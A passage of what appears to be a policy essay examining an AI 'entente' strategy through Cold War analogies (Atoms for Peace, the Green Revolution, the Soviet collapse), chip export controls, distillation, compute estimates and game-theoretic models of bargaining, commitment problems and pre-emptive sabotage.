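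Dependence on imported fuel was the other restraint. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear programme in 1977, most thought they had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden planned in the late 1940s to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear energy, but became too dependent on American supplies to go through with it.

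Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Miller left out research reactors such as CIRUS. Fuhrmann included agreements with more than twenty countries that never began to build a power reactor. Fuhrmann's approach also has a problem of cause and effect, since a government that already wants the bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. The most dangerous assistance seems to have left a country with skills and a source of plutonium but little continuing need for its supplier. Large power stations that ran on imported fuel gave suppliers far more influence.

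Atoms for Peace therefore has a better record as a system of control than India's test alone would suggest. The IAEA and its inspections grew out of it, and outsiders caught and stopped weapons efforts in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Its record on abundance is modest compared with what Strauss predicted. Sixty years after the speech, Nuclear Engineering International counted 438 working power reactors in 30 countries and Taiwan, but none of them had electricity too cheap to meter.

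### Kitchens and the Soviet promise to overtake America

In July 1959 the United States opened an exhibition of American life in a Moscow park. Vice-President Richard Nixon showed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a model house with a fully equipped kitchen and told him an ordinary American steelworker could afford it. Khrushchev mocked the gadgets, asking whether Americans had a machine that put food in the mouth and pushed it down. He also predicted that the Soviet Union would catch up within about seven years and wave as it passed. About 2.7 million people visited the exhibition, and the Americans only wanted Soviet citizens to compare the kitchen with their own.

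The economist Walt Rostow turned the comparison into a theory in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*. He thought every society passes through five stages, from traditional farming to mass consumption. The crucial one is the "take-off", when investment rises from about 5% of national income to 10% or more and growth becomes self-sustaining. He wrote that communism is a disease of the transition, which strikes countries when the old order has broken down and the new one isn't yet working. He thought well-timed aid could get a country through this period. Other economists, notably Simon Kuznets, could not find the sudden jump in investment in the historical figures. Rostow still became national security adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, who combined development projects with a war in Vietnam and failed to save the South Vietnamese government.

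Khrushchev put his promise in writing in the programme that the Soviet Communist Party adopted in October 1961. It committed the country to overtake the United States in output per person by 1970 and to provide an abundance of goods for everyone by 1980, with rent-free housing and free public transport. The Soviet Union took the same message to newly independent countries through aid and industrial projects. Many people there admired its rapid industrialisation.

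The dates made the promise easy to check. In June 1962, eight months after the congress, the government raised the price of meat and butter by a quarter or more. Workers in the city of Novocherkassk went on strike, and soldiers shot and killed more than twenty people. The next year, after a bad harvest, Moscow had to buy grain from the West. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per person was a little over a third of the American level in the early 1970s and only about 30% by 1990. The party quietly dropped the deadlines when it revised the programme in 1986. A government that promises abundance by a fixed date gives its citizens a way to measure its failure. The same would apply to democracies that promised the world cures and rapid growth from AI.

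### The Green Revolution

William Gaud, who ran the American aid agency USAID, named the Green Revolution in a speech in March 1968. He said new farming methods held the makings of a revolution unlike the "violent Red Revolution" of the Soviets. The aim was to feed fast-growing populations before hunger pushed them towards communism. The work had begun in the 1940s in Mexico, where the Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug later led. Breeders produced short, sturdy wheat and rice plants that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Farmers needed fertiliser and reliable water to get the full benefit.

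The research centres gave the seeds away, but American food aid came with pressure. From 1965 to 1967, President Johnson released grain to India in small instalments, partly to make its government invest in agriculture and partly because he resented its criticism of the Vietnam War. India changed its farm policy but not its position on the war.

The Green Revolution delivered more of what its sponsors promised than any other programme in this history. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have eaten about 13% to 14% fewer calories by 2000, and food prices would have been at least a third higher.

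Not everyone gained equally. Farmers with irrigated land and money for fertiliser adopted the seeds first. Of the more than 300 studies from the 1970s and 1980s that Donald Freebairn reviewed, over 80% reported growing inequality. Some later work was more favourable. Peter Hazell and C. Ramasamy returned to a district of southern India after ten years and found large income gains among small farmers and landless labourers too. Early studies probably covered the period when richer farmers had adopted the seeds and poorer ones had not.

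The green revolution's political effects are much less clear than its effects on harvests. In 1969 India's Home Ministry warned that tension between landowners and labourers could turn the green revolution red. South Vietnamese farmers took up the new rice enthusiastically in the late 1960s, but their government still fell in 1975, and the communists who replaced it kept growing the rice. The seeds worked equally well under any government, and farmers could save part of each harvest to plant the next, so no supplier could withdraw them from a country that chose the other side.

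### What brought about 1991

Whether AI could bring about Amodei's "eternal 1991" depends partly on why the Soviet Union collapsed that year. Historians disagree about the causes, and some give Western abundance more weight than others do.

Some accounts of the Soviet collapse stress the economy. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found in 1995 that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, after allowing for investment and education. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union fell further behind because it was cut off from the international networks in which Western companies developed and made advanced products. Western governments had added to this isolation by restricting exports of sensitive technology. The entente strategy similarly combines rapid progress at home with limits on rivals' access to technology.

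Some Soviet leaders felt the contrast with Western prosperity. Boris Yeltsin, the future Russian president, visited a Houston supermarket in September 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves filled him with despair for the Soviet people. But the economic explanation for the Soviet collapse also includes causes that have little to do with Western abundance. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's first post-Soviet reforms, put great weight on the fall in oil prices in 1985 and 1986, which left the Soviet government struggling to pay for imported grain.

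Seeing a richer society does not always turn people against their own. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden who could not. The viewers were more satisfied with the East German government, perhaps because the programmes entertained them and made life there more bearable.

Other historians attribute the Soviet collapse mainly to Mikhail Gorbachev's choices. Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* that the Soviet system of 1985 was stagnant but stable, and could have carried on for years. It faced no mass revolt and still had a loyal army and police. Gorbachev loosened censorship, allowed contested elections and in 1989 refused to use force to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. China's leaders sent soldiers against protesters in Beijing that year and kept power. In this account, Western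 abundance helped persuade Gorbachev that his country needed reform, but it didn't determine which reforms he chose. He could have tried freer markets under strict party rule, as China did.

Nationalism explains why reform ended in the break-up of the Soviet Union. Mark Beissinger, who catalogued thousands of protests across the Soviet republics, showed how success in one republic encouraged nationalists in others. The Baltic states wanted to reverse the Soviet annexation of 1940, and would have wanted this even if the shops had been full. More than 90% of voters in Ukraine chose independence on 1 December 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved later that month. Some of those voters expected independence to make them richer, so prosperity also played a small part.

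These explanations fit together reasonably well. Economic failure made Soviet leaders look for a way out, Gorbachev picked one that weakened the party's control, and nationalists used the opening. Western abundance contributed mainly to the leaders' search for a way out. It was not enough by itself to bring down a communist government. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in the early 1990s and North Korea suffered a famine soon afterwards, but both governments survived.

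AI might widen the gap in prosperity between democracies and their rivals far beyond what it was in the 1980s. But the gap would have the same effect only if a rival leader responded as Gorbachev did. China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely to avoid repeating it. In 2012, Xi Jinping reportedly told officials that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist.

The victory of 1991 did not last. Russia's recorded output fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s, and the West offered nothing on the scale of the Marshall Plan. Many Russians came to associate democracy with poverty and humiliation, and Vladimir Putin rebuilt an authoritarian state with considerable public support. An AI coalition that wanted a lasting victory would have to deliver prosperity to the defeated side even after it no longer needed its leverage.

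### What carries over to AI

AI raises much the same political problem as Atoms for Peace. A leading country offers a technology that others want, tries to stop them from using it for weapons, and hopes to gain their support. The recipients have their own aims and can use competition between suppliers to get better terms. India found a second supplier after 1974. Countries that dislike the American terms for AI can turn to China, and Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that American experts think Washington pays too little attention to how China spreads its open-source models abroad.

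An AI model is harder to control after it is shared than a power reactor is. A reactor is a large building in a known place. Inspectors can count its fuel rods, and it stops working if nobody refuels it. A model's weights are a computer file, which anyone who has it can copy, move across a border in minutes and run on suitable chips without further help from its maker. An American government that regretted sharing a model's weights would be in a weaker position than Canada was with CIRUS, because India could not simply copy the reactor. Downloadable models have more in common with the seeds of the Green Revolution.

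Other parts of the AI stack are more like reactors. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and few companies can make their most advanced chips. A country that uses a model over the internet, without holding its weights, depends on the supplier every day, as Taiwan depended on American uranium. So a coalition that wants to enforce conditions would do better to offer access and computing capacity than to give its models away. But this dependence also makes the offer less attractive, as Canadian and European fears of an American "kill switch" showed in June 2026.

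Peaceful use is also harder to define and check for AI than for nuclear technology. Making a bomb from a civilian reactor's fuel required a separate plant to extract the plutonium, and inspectors could look for that plant. A general-purpose model that helps design a medicine may later help design a weapon on the same chips, with no change visible from outside. The suppliers of CIRUS and India could not even agree on whether an explosion could serve "peaceful purposes". An AI agreement would need a definition of peaceful use that works for millions of everyday requests, and a way to check those requests without spying on the recipient country's doctors and officials.

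Eisenhower's government also owned the nuclear fuel it was giving away and decided who received it, because American law had reserved the fuel to the state. Private companies own the leading AI models, and their investors expect a return, so a coalition of governments that promised AI to the world would have to buy it from these companies or compel them to provide it. Amodei's timetable for AI would also leave far less time to correct mistakes than the decades available during the Cold War. The United States began exporting nuclear technology in the mid-1950s and did not require its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities until 1978.

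## How the lead is to be won and kept

Anthropic's May 2026 paper on the contest with China is the fullest account of how democracies could get ahead and stay ahead. It puts American models at least several months ahead today and suggests that the United States and its allies could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, they would keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, close the routes by which those developers get chips anyway, and stop them from training on the outputs of American models. The paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months.

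### Chips as the bottleneck

Anthropic grants that Chinese developers have talent, data and cheap electricity. They lack chips, and the revenue to buy them on an American scale. China can't simply make its own, because the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories rely on older machines, which foreign firms help to maintain. They also struggle to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy.

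The paper gives two figures for the size of the shortage. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of the two companies' product plans. Anthropic does not name the analysis, but it appears to be one that Chris McGuire, a former US official, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. The second figure, from another unnamed study, is that if the United States tightens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

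The Huawei figure compares one year's output at two companies. Chinese developers also use chips from other Chinese makers, older stock, and American chips that they buy under licence, smuggle or rent, so the 4% figure greatly understates their supply. Huawei's share could also fall while its production grew. If Huawei doubled its output in 2027 and Nvidia quadrupled its own, the share would drop from 4% to 2%. The 11-fold advantage is a forecast of what stricter rules would achieve.

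### Smuggled and rented chips

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips. Renting chips abroad was simpler, and the export controls did not cover it. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

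On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict Chinese firms' renting of advanced US chips overseas. Under a new Commerce Department rule, companies need a licence to send such chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier, in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The rule also introduces licence requirements for friendly countries, with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil listed in a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

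It is too early to see what the rule has done. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr reports a 90-day delay.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation lets a developer gain some of the leader's abilities without the leader's chips. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

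Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive question once and train on the answer repeatedly.

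An office of programmers could easily generate five thousand answers in the course of its work, so an American company would have trouble spotting a project like this from its volume alone. The campaigns Anthropic complains about, which use thousands of fraudulent accounts, should be easier to detect.

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have in turn built products on Chinese open models, which their makers published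 for others to use.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement.

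The Shanghai researchers themselves pointed out that developers who rely too heavily on distillation have to wait for somebody else's breakthroughs. Distillation can keep Chinese companies close behind, but it's hard to see how it could put them in front. Stopping it should therefore lengthen the American lead, though nobody has yet shown by how much.

### How large the gap is

Independent estimates put the gap well below 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the strongest cyber skills of any model with freely downloadable weights. Its scores matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

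That estimate covers a single skill, and it compares open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with America. Anthropic notes that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves, so the true gap could be smaller. American companies also have unreleased models, which could make it larger. China Daily's figure of about 3% doesn't necessarily conflict with a gap of several months, since the last few points on a test can take a long time to gain.

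Four years of chip controls have not obviously widened the gap. Anthropic blames smuggling, renting and distillation. Another possible explanation is that a chip advantage improves models less than the company believes. The November rule offers a partial test. If the government enforces it well and Chinese models are still about seven months behind in 2028, the second explanation will look much stronger.

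### How compute is supposed to turn into a lasting lead

Anthropic expects the lead to grow because, in its words, better algorithms are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Researchers need chips to test ideas for training models more efficiently. A company with more chips can run more tests and find more ideas that work, and each successful idea makes all its chips more productive. Once AI models can do research themselves, a company with more chips can also run more AI researchers.

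Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose two countries have equally good researchers, but one has 11 times as much compute for experiments. By this formula, its software improves about 2.9 times as fast (11 to the power 0.45). If AI systems do all the research, and the country with more chips can also run 11 times as many of them, both terms are 11 times as large and progress is 11 times as fast. For the next few years, the advantage will probably fall between these two figures, because people will still do part of the work. The example shows why Anthropic thinks AI systems doing research will make chips more decisive.

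There is good evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that research there had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much.

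Outsiders can't check these estimates properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Both explanations of the speed-up support the case for denying chips, because automated AI researchers and experiments both need them. But evidence from one company can't show that a leader pulls away from its followers. Anthropic says that Chinese developers also use American models as research tools, so they already benefit from some of the speed-up.

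### What Kaplan's figures change

The May paper states that most improvements in AI performance have historically come from using more compute. In December, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally estimated. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if the balance shifted recently, but the change in emphasis matters for a policy that relies on chips.

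Kaplan also published figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, but according to an Anthropic co-founder cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit of 10^26 operations includes it.

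This is not an enormous amount of hardware. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about four months. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth $2.5 billion. At $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, that would buy at least 50,000 chips. One smuggling operation on that scale could supply enough chips to train a model like most of this year's Claudes, if the chips' owners knew Anthropic's methods. Anthropic's strongest models may well have needed more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN.

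A rival with fewer chips can also wait for training to require less compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times for models that catch up with an existing one. A commenter objected that this figure depends heavily on a few models that used compute wastefully, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3.

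These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a rival with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would need to match one of the leader's models. The estimate assumes that the rival learns each new method as soon as the leader does.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Estimate from | Time to make up an 11-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Earlier research, 2012 to 2023 | 26 months |
| 6 times | Epoch AI | 16 months |
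| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 7 months |

If efficiency improves at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the delay falls within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months. That target is plausible only if the leader has an 11-fold advantage and efficiency doesn't improve much faster than that. The delay would be longer if the leader kept its methods secret, and shorter if the rival put a larger share of its chips into a single model. Even a short delay could matter a great deal if AI is advancing quickly, because each month would bring a larger improvement.

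DeepSeek showed how much efficient methods can achieve. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, Nvidia chips with reduced performance for the Chinese market. That figure excludes earlier experiments, where Anthropic thinks a chip shortage hurts most.

Some methods also work far better with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that saves only 10% in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A developer without the chips for large runs would benefit less from such a technique even if the leader published it.

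Kaplan's figures therefore weaken the claim that chip controls can stop China from building a particular model. Controls could still slow China down, because a country short of chips can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of whatever it builds. But secrecy becomes nearly as important as chips. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家. If so, a leak of its methods could undo much of what the controls achieve, and export rules can't prevent such a leak.

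### Whether the controls build a Chinese chip industry

Critics of the export controls, of whom Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best known, argue that the controls force China to build the chip industry it lacks. Chinese AI companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips because they were better. Once these companies could no longer count on getting Nvidia's chips, Huawei gained customers it could not have won on quality.

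There is evidence for this. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many American officials. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese chipmakers planned to triple their output of AI processors the following year. That December, a Reuters investigation described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, built with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one.

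Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips long before the controls. Its main state investment fund dates from 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan from 2015. The company also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud provider who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and rejected the idea that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. The Chinese government's behaviour also suggests that imports would not slow this push. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it.

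ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith and ignoring evidence against them. On this question the accusation is partly fair. The dates of China's investment plans show that it wanted its own chip industry regardless of the export controls, but the controls probably did make private companies switch to Chinese suppliers faster.

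Relaxing the export controls now would be unlikely to reverse China's push for self-sufficiency in chips, since the Chinese government wants it whatever Washington does. In the meantime, Chinese companies would get better chips, which could free more of Huawei's chips for export, as happens in the less favourable of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028.

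## How the lead is to become a bargain

A lead in AI does not force a rival to do anything. Even if the export controls work and American models stay a year or two ahead, the Chinese government could carry on with its own, worse models. Amodei designed the entente strategy to make that choice unattractive.

### The threat and the reward

Amodei describes a coalition of democracies that would use AI to build "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The coalition would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to a wider and wider group of countries if they supported its strategy to promote democracy. Each new member would leave the remaining opponents more isolated, until even the worst of them would do better to give up competing and take the same bargain.

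Amodei thinks the coalition needs a clear advantage but that a temporary one might be enough. A coalition with an 18-month lead, for example, would have to reach a deal in that time or turn the lead into something more durable. He says the plan will take "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick", but doesn't say what the balance should be.

The two halves of the offer suit different countries. Kenya has no prospect of building frontier models, so it gives up little by joining and nobody needs to threaten it. China would give up a great deal, so the plan relies on countries like Kenya joining to put pressure on it. China is still far from isolated. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

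### The coalition plan of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turned the bargain into terms of membership. The coalition would keep making it more attractive to be inside and less attractive to be outside. Members would cooperate in six fields:

- They would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and jointly deny them to adversaries.
- They would adopt compatible safety tests for AI models, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons.
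- They would use trade and regulatory policy to spread the benefits faster. Amodei's example is medicine, where similar approval rules could speed up the testing of drugs developed with AI.
- They would defend one another, and make sure that together they produced enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing capacity.
- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it.
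- They would coordinate economic support, because a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

Some of these fields, such as compatible safety tests and drug approvals, would become more useful with each country that joined. But the chip embargo and the defence pact are aimed at countries outside the group, so they would lose most of their purpose if Amodei's hope of universal membership came true.

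The rule against repression is the hardest condition for China to accept, because its government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance. The rule would also restrict the United States, because Amodei wants members to have safeguards like those he recommends for his own country. One of these would stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance, which current law allows.

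He doesn't say which benefits the coalition would withhold from countries that stayed out. In his 2024 essay he wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poorer countries. A coalition that believed this would find it hard to refuse a country a malaria vaccine because of its foreign policy. Other governments might expect this and wait for the vaccine without joining.

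### When a rival would accept

A small model helps to show what a rival government has to weigh. It accepts the bargain if

r·b − c > q·w − (1 − q)·l

The left side is the value of accepting. The coalition offers a benefit b and keeps its promise to deliver it with probability r. The rival loses c by giving up competition, whether or not the benefit arrives. The right side is the value of competing. The rival catches up with probability q and gains w, or fails and loses l.

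Suppose, for illustration, that b = 60, c = 30, q = 0.2, w = 100 and l = 20. Competing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4 to the rival. If the rival fully trusts the promise (r = 1), accepting is worth 60 − 30 = 30, so it accepts. If it thinks the coalition is as likely to break the promise as to keep it (r = 0.5), accepting is worth 30 − 30 = 0, so it refuses, even though the offer and the coalition's strength are the same. With these numbers, the rival accepts only if it believes the chance that the coalition will keep its word is above about 57%.

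| Case | Accepting is worth | Competing is worth | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust (r = 1) | 30 | 4 | accepts |
| Half trust (r = 0.5) | 0 | 4 | refuses |
| Half trust, and failure costs more (l = 30) | 0 | −4 | accepts |
| Full trust, but a better chance of catching up (q = 0.45) | 30 | 34 | refuses |
| Full trust, but giving up costs more (c = 60) | 0 | 4 | refuses |

The third case illustrates the entente's stick, since a rival that distrusts the coalition may still give in if it fears the consequences of losing. In the fourth, a rival with close to an even chance of catching up refuses even an offer it fully trusts, which is why the bargain depends on the export controls.

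The fifth case fits China best. A ruling party that depends on censorship would count losing it as part of c, and might put its own survival above any increase in national income. Aschenbrenner's version of the deal keeps c lower than Amodei's does because it guarantees non-interference.

The value of catching up, w, is also uncertain. Setting it at 100 assumes that the rival can control the AI it builds. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against American security interests whatever one's politics, and he has long warned that nobody knows how to control such systems. If Chinese leaders came to share this fear and w fell to 20, competing would be worth −12 to them and they would accept even a half-trusted offer. But the same fear ought to make the coalition less keen to race ahead.

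The model leaves out cheating by the rival, which could sign the agreement, collect the benefits and continue its programme in secret. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

The most awkward feature of the bargain is that military superiority strengthens the coalition's threat but also leaves the coalition freer to break its promise. Once the rival has given up its advanced AI, the coalition no longer needs its cooperation and could withhold the promised benefits or add new demands.

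Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The standard account is James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which asks why rational governments ever fight, since war harms both sides and there is nearly always some settlement both would prefer. Fearon gives two main answers. Governments may have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may be able to identify a fair settlement but not trust each other to stick to it.

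A numerical example shows how the second problem can lead to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The weaker one has a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 30 to the weaker state and 50 to the stronger, so both prefer any division that gives the weaker one between 30 and 50 to war.

Now suppose the stronger state will have powerful AI next year, which will cut the weaker state's chance of winning to 10%. War will then be worth nothing to the weaker state and 80 to the stronger, so the stronger state will have no reason to concede more than 20. It can promise today to hand over 40 next year, but nobody could force it to keep that promise. The weaker state therefore does better by fighting now, which is worth 30 to it, than by waiting for at most 20.

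Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism operates when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power. One of his examples is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. The border region that Germany demanded contained the country's main fortifications, and after giving it up Czechoslovakia could not resist the next demand. AI affects future bargaining power to an unusual degree. The entente asks a rival to give up the capability that would let it object if the terms later changed.

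Chinese officials would have specific reasons to doubt the bargain. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei urged democracies to weaken autocracies from the inside, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to live peacefully alongside them. The US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied even to users in allied countries.

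Amodei recognises the problem where authoritarian countries are concerned. When he discusses slowing AI down by agreement in the January essay, he says he can't see how anyone could convince them to stop, given "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism". His own bargain also requires them to stop. Presumably the coalition's superiority would hold the rival to its side of the deal, but nothing comparable would hold the coalition to its own.

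The coalition could make its promise more believable by delivering much of the benefits in advance, in a form it can't take back. For instance, it could build chip factories in the rival's territory or hand over model weights. But these would also help the rival catch up if it broke the deal. Access over the internet would not reassure the rival, because the coalition could switch it off.

Outside inspection would help both sides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that AI might eventually help too, by monitoring agreements or making commitments binding. No government has yet shown how this would work.

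### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Besides accepting the offer or competing, a rival that distrusts it can damage the leader's AI programme while it still has the means. Suppose, in the model above, that sabotage doubles the rival's chance of catching up to 0.4 but provokes retaliation that lowers its payoff by 10. Sabotage followed by competition is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 18. This is more than ordinary competition (4) or a half-trusted deal (0), but less than a fully trusted deal (30). The rival now prefers the deal only if it believes the promise is more than 80% likely to be kept, up from 57% without the option of sabotage.

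*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that the threat of sabotage already deters any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They called the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs. If these failed, it could attack power supplies or, at the extreme, bomb data centres. Because such attacks are easier to carry out than to defend against, they expected each great power to hold back from such a bid.

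If they are right, the entente strategy has a serious problem. The coalition needs a decisive lead to make its offer compelling, but approaching one would provoke an attack. They still favour competition, through a stronger economy and military and measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but they want states to stop short of a bid for dominance.

The LessWrong forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory directly and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war particularly plausible if the leading state won't or can't credibly promise not to dominate its adversaries.

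There are also good reasons to think that a rival would hold back. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still theoretical, and that many politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a well-funded programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over an activity that looks harmless from outside. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A government would probably need clear evidence of this before attacking, and an AI developer can hide its progress much more easily than the Soviet Union could hide missiles in Cuba.

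In a 2025 essay for RAND that Rendall and colleagues cite, Fearon himself argued that countermeasures could defeat attempts to use AI to find a country's submarines or shoot down its missiles, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. This weakens the case for an early strike, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has less to fear from falling behind. It also weakens the threat behind Amodei's bargain, because a China with a secure nuclear arsenal could turn the bargain down, accept slower growth and remain safe from conquest.

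### A comparison with climate clubs

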